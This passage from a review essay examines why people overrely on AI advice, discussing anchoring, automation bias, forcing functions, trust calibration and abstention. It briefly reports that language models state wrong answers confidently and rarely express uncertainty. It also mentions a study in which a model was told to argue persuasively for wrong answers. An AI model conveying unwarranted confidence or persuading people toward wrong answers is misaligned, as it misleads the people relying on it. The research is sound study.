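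Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A rational person multiplies the odds they started with by the odds from the evidence and the odds from the AI's answer. An anchored person gives the AI's answer too much weight, which the formula represents as a power w greater than 1:

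final odds = starting odds × odds from the evidence × (odds from the AI's answer)^w.

Suppose a teacher has to predict whether a student will pass, and starts out thinking a pass and a fail are equally likely. The student's record favours failing by 6 to 1. An AI that is right 80% of the time predicts a pass, which favours passing by 4 to 1. With w = 1, the odds of a pass are 4 to 6, or a 40% chance, so the teacher predicts a fail. With w = 1.5, the AI's answer counts as 8 to 1, so the chance of a pass rises to 57% and the teacher agrees with the AI.

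However, a teacher who doesn't anchor but believes the AI is right eight times out of nine would also count its answer as 8 to 1. The two teachers would make the same decision for different reasons, so an experimenter who wants to detect anchoring has to know how often people believe the AI is right.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists were studying a similar problem, automation bias, in aircraft cockpits long before today's AI systems. Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite contradictory information. Errors of commission are clearly overreliance, but errors of omission are overreliance only if an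 alarm's silence counts as an answer.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and told students which button to press. Over eight flights, it handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

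| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better overall across the 100 events than students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. The article's abstract says that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

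The mistakes are still hard to excuse, because the students had the information they needed to avoid them. Every student with the aid remembered that the gauges were accurate. On average, they also guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so too much trust in its overall accuracy can't explain the average result. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often did follow fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44), but this could be because students who looked at the gauges noticed more of its mistakes.

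A choice to save effort is harder to rule out. The joystick task needed constant attention, and the students took part for course credit, so they may have had little reason to keep looking at the gauges. But it isn't clear what they used any saved attention for, since students with the aid were not significantly better at tracking the target and reported trying just as hard as the others.

Skitka also asked whether people fail to look at contrary evidence or look at it and dismiss it. Three questionnaire studies, with 200 students in total, described a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed, for example about which of two aircraft engines to shut down. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the averages were close to zero (0.01, −0.01 and 0.04). Skitka concluded that students in the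 simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges. This supports the view that people look for less evidence when they have an automated answer, and counts against the view that they undervalue the evidence they see. But reading about a gauge on paper is much easier than remembering to look at one while steering, so the questionnaires are only indirect evidence about the simulator.

When one source recommended doing something and the other recommended doing nothing, students also tended to follow the one that recommended action. The aid in the simulator always told students to press something, so some errors of commission may have come from this preference for action and not from deference to a computer.

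In another simulator experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors of omission or commission. Neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with the normal training to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), reviewing omission errors with alerting systems, warn that the word "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, because organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

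### Does more time reduce anchoring?

If people adjust too little because adjusting takes effort and time, giving them more time should help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from facts such as absences, past failures and weekly study hours. The participants first practised on 15 students, seeing the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each one. To induce anchoring, the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and they chose practice cases that fitted this figure. Its true accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on new data.

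Participants then judged 36 more students, this time seeing the AI's prediction for each. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to create a mistake that participants should have been able to catch. This lowered the AI's accuracy to 58.3%. Participants judged the students in blocks of nine, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and could not move on early.

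Participants disagreed with the AI on the eight reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. On the other 28 predictions, they disagreed only about 10% of the time at every time limit, which is so low that Collins suspects an error in the chart.

The effect of time is only just significant. Disagreement rose by about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, and each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The experiment also had no group without an AI, and people who have 10 seconds to read ten facts will probably make more mistakes than people who have 25, even without an answer to start from.

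A second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without an AI. This time the AI lacked three useful facts that the participants could see. People alone were right 61.9% of the time, and the AI was right 60% of the time. The most interesting cases are the AI's wrong, low-confidence predictions.

| Group | Seconds per low-confidence case | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
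|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 36.2% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 36.4% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 25 | 43.8% |

There were only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, anyone else who was wrong had given the same answer. Among people with 25 seconds, seeing the AI's prediction raised agreement with its mistakes from 38.2% to 62.5%. But giving people 25 seconds instead of 17.5 made almost no difference, which casts doubt on the first experiment's result. Telling people that the AI had low confidence helped more. Rastogi and colleagues think this helped people move away from the anchor, but it also gave them a reason to trust those predictions less, so trust explains the improvement at least as well.

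### Were these people biased or misled?

Collins objects to calling this behaviour anchoring bias. The participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and the practice cases had confirmed it. People who believe this should follow the AI unless they have strong evidence against it, so they will repeat many of its mistakes. They would have had to ignore the AI completely to do as well as the unaided group when it was wrong, and would have lost its help when it was right. Collins also points out that the groups that followed fewer wrong predictions also followed fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 61.9% in every group that saw the AI.

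In the anchoring formula, an answer from an AI that is 85% accurate, as participants were told, is worth odds of about 5.7 to 1. If the AI is 58.3% accurate, the true figure in the first experiment, its answer is worth only 1.4 to 1. A researcher who assumed that participants knew the true figure would conclude that w was about 5, a very large bias, when participants had in fact believed what the researchers told them. Collins is right that the amount of agreement in these experiments is not evidence of anchoring.

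The objection matters less for the finding about time. Participants had heard the same 85% figure whichever time limit they faced, so the deception can't explain why they caught more mistakes with 25 seconds than with 10. But Collins's second objection, that the researchers could only observe whether people disagreed with the AI, does apply here. Some people may start from the AI's answer and gradually move away from it, while others may defer to it unless they find a clear reason not to. Both groups will disagree more often when they have more time to find reasons.

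Collins then argues that people usually anchor on AI advice too little. As evidence, Collins reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate. Underreliance is indeed common, but that does not rule out anchoring, because the same person can keep a wrong AI answer in one case and reject a right one in the next.

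Neither objection explains the flight simulator results. Skitka and colleagues had accurately told the students that the aid was less reliable than the gauges, and some students still followed the aid when a gauge contradicted it.

### Making people think first

If people agree with wrong AI answers because they see them before thinking for themselves, making them think first should help. Methods for doing this are called cognitive forcing functions. They came to AI research from medicine, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Jessica Hullman (2022), in *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, notes that researchers propose similar remedies for careless sharing of misinformation and poor security decisions.

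Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions for AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in the photograph, so people could often catch the mistake by looking for themselves.

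In one forcing design, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with a version without AI. The results for picking the right ingredient to remove were as follows:

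| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

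Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people accepted correct suggestions, but this can be estimated from their averages. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. People in the ordinary designs scored 56% overall and 8% when the AI was wrong, so they must have scored about 72% when it was right. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore raised scores by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and lowered them by about 5 points on the rest, so the overall score hardly changed. The 5-point loss is only approximate because the published averages are rounded and statistically adjusted.

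The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, but only the first drop was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Both groups also became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The gap between the groups was clearer on the full decision, where only the high scorers improved significantly.

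The people who enjoy thinking overrelied more, probably because the low scorers made more mistakes of their own. When the AI was wrong in the ordinary designs, the low scorers picked a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for the high scorers. Those mistakes don't count as overreliance, so a low overreliance rate can come from poor judgment as well as from careful checking.

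Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. The high scorers, who seemed to benefit most from the forcing designs, liked and trusted them less. That could limit the designs' use in practice. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva says consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, no matter how much those systems improve their decisions.

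### Why forcing might work

Buçinca and colleagues explain their result with dual-process theory. They argue that people rarely examine each suggestion and instead follow rules of thumb about when to trust the AI, and that cognitive forcing interrupts this habit and makes them deliberate.

Another explanation, from the effort account, is that forcing reduces the work people save by accepting an answer. Accepting normally spares them the work of finding their own answer, but once they have made their own choice, they have already done that work. If they have to wait 30 seconds anyway, thinking takes no extra time. In the acceptance rule of Holstein and colleagues, the effort of solving the problem no longer counts, so a rational person will accept less often. When people have to click to see the suggestion, accepting it takes slightly more effort than before.

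Both explanations predict less overreliance, so the main result is consistent with either. Acceptance fell by an estimated 16 points for wrong suggestions but only about 5 for right ones, which suggests that people examined the photographs more carefully. If forcing had only made accepting more of a nuisance, acceptance should have fallen by a similar amount for both. It is unclear why people had not looked as carefully before. Possible reasons include a habit of mind and a choice to save effort.

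Some other results fit the effort account better. Skitka's "Verify" message reminded people to check but did not make checking any easier, and it had no effect. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people received an AI's solution with a full explanation, part of one, or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanation was meant to make people work out the rest. It reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more. If people overrelied mainly because nothing forced them to think, the partial explanation should have worked better. The full explanation probably made the solution easier to check.

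Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer outputs from language models. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans, and drafts based on those plans, for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or irrelevant step. Before giving final feedback, one group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked to proceed.

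Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that considered what might change. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, and neither differed significantly from the control group. So forcing people to think about a plan did not reliably help them find its errors, and the kind of thinking may matter. Looking for a plan's assumptions might lead someone to a faulty step, while imagining how an important step could fail might draw their attention away from the faulty one. The effort account can also explain the weak results. Participants had to answer the questions whether or not they then accepted the plan, and they still had to find the error themselves.

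However, the paper's statistical model contradicts its raw figures. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but appears to be the least accurate in the model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In the model, people also do better on the tasks with planted errors, though they did worse in the raw figures. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting inaccurate feedback, in which case looking for assumptions may have worked better than the control after all. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against looking for assumptions.

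### When anchoring is a good use of limited thinking

Resource-rational analysis, a theory that both Collins and Rastogi et al. mention, makes bias and effort hard to separate. It defines the best way of thinking as the one that gives the best results after subtracting the time and effort it takes. Researchers then compare people with that standard instead of with a perfect reasoner who has unlimited time. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman argued in 2015 that starting from an anchor and adjusting can be rational in this sense, and Lieder and Griffiths developed the approach further in 2020. It resembles rational inattention, but it covers the steps of a person's reasoning as well as how much information they take in.

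Suppose an AI's estimate is 20 points too high, and each round of thinking removes half of the remaining error. The first round removes 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25. A rational person stops when the next round would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth.

| Cost of each point of error | Cost of each round of thinking | Rounds worth doing | Error that remains |
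|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 6 cents | 1 | 10 points |
| 1 cent | 2 cents | 3 | 2.5 points |
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 5 | 0.6 points |

In every row, the final answer is still too close to the AI's estimate, but the person has made the best use of their effort. Real people don't know exactly how wrong the first answer is, though they may learn from experience how much further thought usually helps. The example also shows why anchoring should shrink when thinking becomes easier or accuracy more valuable, as the effort account predicts for overreliance.

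Finding that people adjust too little does not show that the bias account is right. Effort may explain why people anchor, because further adjustment takes more thinking. But this theory is easy to abuse, since a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming the right amount of effort. To test the theory, experimenters have to measure that effort separately, or vary it and predict how behaviour will change.

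### What would still count as bias

A sensible use of effort would not easily explain why people are influenced by an answer they know is worthless, as in the experiment with the wheel. To test for the same effect with AI, researchers could truthfully tell people that its suggestions are random, then measure whether people still agree with them more often than chance. Ignoring a random suggestion takes very little effort, so people who care about being right should do it.

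Another experiment could separate anchoring from mistaken trust by showing half the participants the AI's answer before the facts and the other half the same answer after them, with the same time for each. If anchoring causes agreement, people who see the answer first should agree with it more often. Mistaken trust doesn't predict this difference, because both groups would have the same beliefs about the AI. Buçinca and colleagues used a similar design in which people chose before seeing the AI's answer, but choosing first also took more effort, so order wasn't the only thing that changed.

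People would also be biased if they looked at a gauge that contradicted a computer and misjudged what it meant because of what the computer had said. Skitka used questionnaires to look for something like this and found no general preference for the computer. Finally, a bias should persist when checking is easy and a mistake would be serious. The students in the flight simulator could check a gauge at a glance, but they lost nothing by being wrong.

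Pilots come closer to meeting this last condition. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated airline flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded of five other signs of a fire that they could check, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A mistaken belief about the warning system does not easily explain why they broke their own rule. They could still have been choosing to save effort, since a mistake in a simulator puts nobody in danger.

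## Mistaken trust: wrong beliefs about the AI and about oneself

According to the trust account, people follow whichever they believe is more accurate, the AI or themselves, and they overrely on the AI when they wrongly believe it is more accurate. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 60% of the time. If the person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, they will switch to its answer whenever the two disagree and accept all of its mistakes. They will do the same if they know the AI's true accuracy but believe they would get only 50% right alone. Telling people how accurate the AI is would help someone who overrates the AI, but not someone who underrates themselves.

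People do seem to consider how likely they are to be right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 participants and an AI. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was right.

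### Trust and calibration

Many researchers follow Lee and See (2004), who define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An experiment with nothing at stake can't capture trust in this sense, so He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, paid participants a bonus for each correct decision.

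Raees and Papangelis cite recent evidence that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in a system as a whole, while overreliance depends on which of its answers people accept.

Trust is well calibrated if it matches how reliable the AI is. Suppose a person estimates the chance that each of 100 AI answers is right. They give the first 50 a 90% chance, but only 30 (60%) are right. They give the other 50 a 60% chance, and 25 (50%) are right. Their estimates are 30 percentage points too high for the first 50 and 10 points too high for the rest, so their average calibration error is 20 points.

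Someone can be well calibrated and still unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Since 55 of the 100 answers are right, a person who gave every answer a 55% chance would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones to reject. Researchers measure the ability to tell them apart, called discrimination, with AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The person in the earlier example scores about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

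### How much people overrate language models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation. They then estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, and others saw trivia questions.

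With the models' ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's internal probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations didn't convey it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy, with an average calibration error of about 29 points for GPT-3.5. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers.

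In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). People may have taken length as a sign of careful thought, although the researchers had produced the long versions by not asking for short ones.

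These results probably exaggerate how much people overrate AI in everyday use. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, including many where it was low. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%, so someone who knew how well these models usually did could still have overestimated them here. The models are also several generations old, and people who were equally confident in a more accurate model would be less mistaken.

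The participants' inflated confidence seems to have done them very little harm. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They would have scored slightly higher by agreeing with the model every time. A mistaken belief causes harm only when it changes which answer a person chooses, and even people with accurate beliefs should have accepted most of the model's answers, because online workers without specialist knowledge get only about 35% of similar questions right.

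### Where the mistaken beliefs come from

Part of the problem is how language models express themselves. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the models then available rarely expressed uncertainty, even when wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Companies train models partly on people's judgments of which response is better, and Zhou and colleagues found that these judgments were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people's preference for longer explanations could have a similar effect on training.

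People also judge explanations by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with AI help. The AI was more likely to be right when its explanation showed a good understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, but people relied on surface features such as quotes. Even so, the AI misled these teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, though this rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. Agreement between AIs is much weaker evidence that an answer is right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

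In an experiment with real incentives, *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people overrely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment. This often left them worse off, and sometimes other people too.

This is good evidence for the trust account, because a label doesn't make advice easier or harder to check. Acting against one's own assessment makes sense for someone who believes that the AI is the better judge. But the label might work in other ways, such as by making people feel less responsible for the decision.

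### Misjudging one's own ability

He and colleagues studied how people's beliefs about themselves affect their reliance on AI. Their 249 participants answered logic questions alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After each set of six, participants estimated how many they had got right.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
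|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overestimated their scores relied on the AI too little, as the trust account predicts. By the same reasoning, people who underestimated their scores should have switched to the AI's answer more often than those who estimated correctly, but they didn't. The experiment therefore doesn't link a lack of confidence to overreliance.

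Even the link with overconfidence may partly reflect how overconfidence was measured. Participants estimated their scores with the AI's help, not their ability to answer alone. The AI was more accurate than most of them, so anyone who ignored it, for whatever reason, would tend to score lower, and a low score makes an overestimate more likely. Ignoring the AI could therefore have led people to overestimate their scores, rather than overconfidence leading them to ignore the AI.

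He and colleagues also tried to correct these beliefs with a four-question tutorial that showed people the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the average error fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14, but they switched to the AI's answers about as often as before. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, a change that could easily be chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves.

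He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have given participants who had underestimated themselves an illusion of superiority over the AI. A simpler explanation is that people who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, so many of them would have done worse on the next set even without the tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on performance.

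Using an AI can also change how much people think they know. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), most of the AI's advice was wrong. People who had access to it almost stopped answering "I don't know" and became more confident in their answers. Yet when they earned nothing for accuracy, they were right only about a third as often as people without the AI.

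### Telling people how accurate the AI is

The most direct way to correct a belief about an AI is to tell people its accuracy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a lie-detection experiment that did this. When the AI was less accurate than people had expected, those who learned its accuracy switched to its guesses less often than those who didn't. When its accuracy matched their expectations, learning it made no difference. The researchers also asked some participants for their expectations before showing them the AI's guesses, and paid them for accurate estimates. Their answers were similar to those of the other participants, so people probably weren't inventing beliefs afterwards to justify their choices.

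The trust account predicts this pattern. An overstated figure, such as the one Rastogi and colleagues gave their participants, should have the opposite effect. However, an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which guesses are wrong, so a low one will tend to make people reject right guesses as well as wrong ones.

A confidence score may be more useful because it varies from one answer to the next. But AI systems' scores are often too high, so people have to learn what they mean. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can. They showed 200 people a cloud of moving dots, an AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence in that prediction. Participants judged whether the prediction was right and then learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right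 half the time.

| Confidence scores | Wrong predictions accepted, early → late | Right predictions accepted, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% → 18% | 72% → 90% |
| Too high | 62% → 19% | about 72% → 92% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 68% → 35% | 51% → 73% |

Over the course of 50 predictions, people learned to accept fewer wrong predictions and more right ones. Reversed scores were much harder to learn from, and 44% of the people who saw them never properly learned the pattern.

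Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's belief that the AI is right, then

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69. When the AI states 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so a typical person believed the AI had a 65% chance of being right. After each answer, b changes by a learning rate times the gap between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and v. With a learning rate of 0.2, one wrong prediction at 50% confidence would lower b by 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The person would then give the next such prediction about a 62% chance of being right.

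These conditions were nearly ideal for learning, because people found out the answer every time and someone who fully understood the confidence scores could have judged 97% of the predictions correctly. Real confidence scores are rarely that informative.

Feedback seems to strongly affect whether people follow wrong AI answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with language models that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. With feedback on the correct answers, people followed the always-right models 67% of the time and the always-wrong ones 21%. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong models 48% of the time and the always-right ones 38%. Outside the laboratory, people often ask an AI about things they don't know and may never find out whether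 it was right, so they may have little chance to correct their beliefs.

### Expressing doubt or declining to answer

Steyvers and colleagues found that people had less confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the answers they doubted.

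Expressing doubt can work better in other settings. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people looking up facts overrelied on an AI less when it expressed uncertainty in the first person.

A more drastic option is for the AI to give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition. For one group, the AI withheld all of its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and told the clinicians that it was leaving the decision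 to them. The results for those predictions were as follows:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to give a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped them from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments patients needed than they did without an AI. They may have taken the AI's silence to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had used similar tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher than without an AI, compared with 13 points among the others. But the two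 groups also differed in age and profession, so experience may not be the reason.

An AI that sometimes declines to answer may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski and colleagues asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision but declined to advise the other group on two decisions chosen at random. The researchers compared how often people in each group changed their answers to match the AI's on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

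Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance of the AI's advice was 38.2% if it had always given advice and 53.3% if it had sometimes declined. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. People's response to an AI that declined varied with how skilled they thought they were, but not with how accurate they were. All of the advice was good, so the experiment shows that confidence in one's own skill goes with rejecting good advice, but it can't show whether declining to answer reduces overreliance.

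Greater trust in the AI doesn't seem to explain the rise among self-rated experts. Compared with other participants, they didn't gain confidence in the AI's recommendations or lose confidence in their own answers. They did report less mental effort (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), and Wolczynski and colleagues argue that weighing constant advice had tired the other self-rated experts. But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point rise.

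### Does overreliance survive accurate beliefs?

If mistaken beliefs cause overreliance, overreliance should disappear once people know how accurate they and the AI are. Any that remains must have another cause. This test works only if people are more likely than the AI to be right when the two disagree. Otherwise, someone with accurate beliefs should follow the AI even though it is sometimes wrong.

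A person may know that an AI is often wrong but still find its argument on a particular question convincing. Experimenters would therefore need to ask people how likely each of the AI's answers is to be right, and how likely their own answer is. If people accept an answer that they consider less likely to be right than their own, mistaken trust can't be the reason.

None of these experiments meets all these conditions. Li and Steyvers left people no way to form their own answers, and Steyvers and colleagues asked most participants questions they knew too little about to improve on the AI's answers. The flight simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues comes closer. The students underrated the aid's accuracy on average but still followed many of its wrong instructions, which leaves bias, effort or both as explanations.

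One experiment by Jones and colleagues shows that people can follow an AI they don't trust. Some of the students talked to a model that argued for the wrong answer on four questions in a row, and they saw the correct answer each time. They later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. But on a fifth question, they switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Anyone judging the model only by its record would have chosen the opposite answer.

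This doesn't rule out mistaken beliefs. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and students were very unsure about the fifth question. Across all the groups, average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation. Students may have distrusted the model in general but believed its argument about this question. The model was right on the fifth question for about half of the students, so the 61% isn't an overreliance rate.

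People can also accept answers they don't trust when checking takes too much effort. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some users said they hadn't verified an AI's medical answers because they trusted it, while many said they had checked because they knew AI could be wrong. But low trust isn't always enough to make people check. Suppose someone would be right 85% of the time alone, but working out an answer takes effort worth $0.02 and a right answer earns $0.05. By the acceptance rule of Holstein and colleagues, they should accept the AI's answer if it has at least a 0.85 − 0.02/0.05 = 45% chance of being right. Someone who thinks the AI is right only half the time would accept every answer. They would report very little trust in the AI on a questionnaire, but behave the same way as someone who trusted it blindly. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to separate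 the effect of effort from that of trust by holding trust constant.

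## Effort: experiments that change the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account by changing how hard an AI's answers were to check and how much people earned for a right answer. In their framework, people choose between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by solving the problem alone or by checking the AI's answer. People compare these strategies by their subjective utility, which is roughly what they expect to gain from each minus the time and thought they expect it to take.

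Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the explanations in most earlier experiments saved people little effort. For example, reading an AI's argument for its answer to a reading comprehension question can take about as much effort as answering the question. They therefore predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

Their first two experiments, which were pre-registered (the hypotheses were publicly recorded in advance), failed to show this. Participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, with or without the AI's answer highlighted. The researchers stopped both experiments early because no effect was close to significant. They noticed many participants had skimmed the five paragraphs for key words, so the longer text may not have been much harder. They also changed their theory. They had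 expected explanations to add effort to easy tasks, but now expected only that explanations would not save effort on them.

This diagnosis may well be right, but a defender of the framework could say the same of any explanation that fails. In most later experiments, researchers guarded against this by deciding in advance which tasks and explanations were easy.

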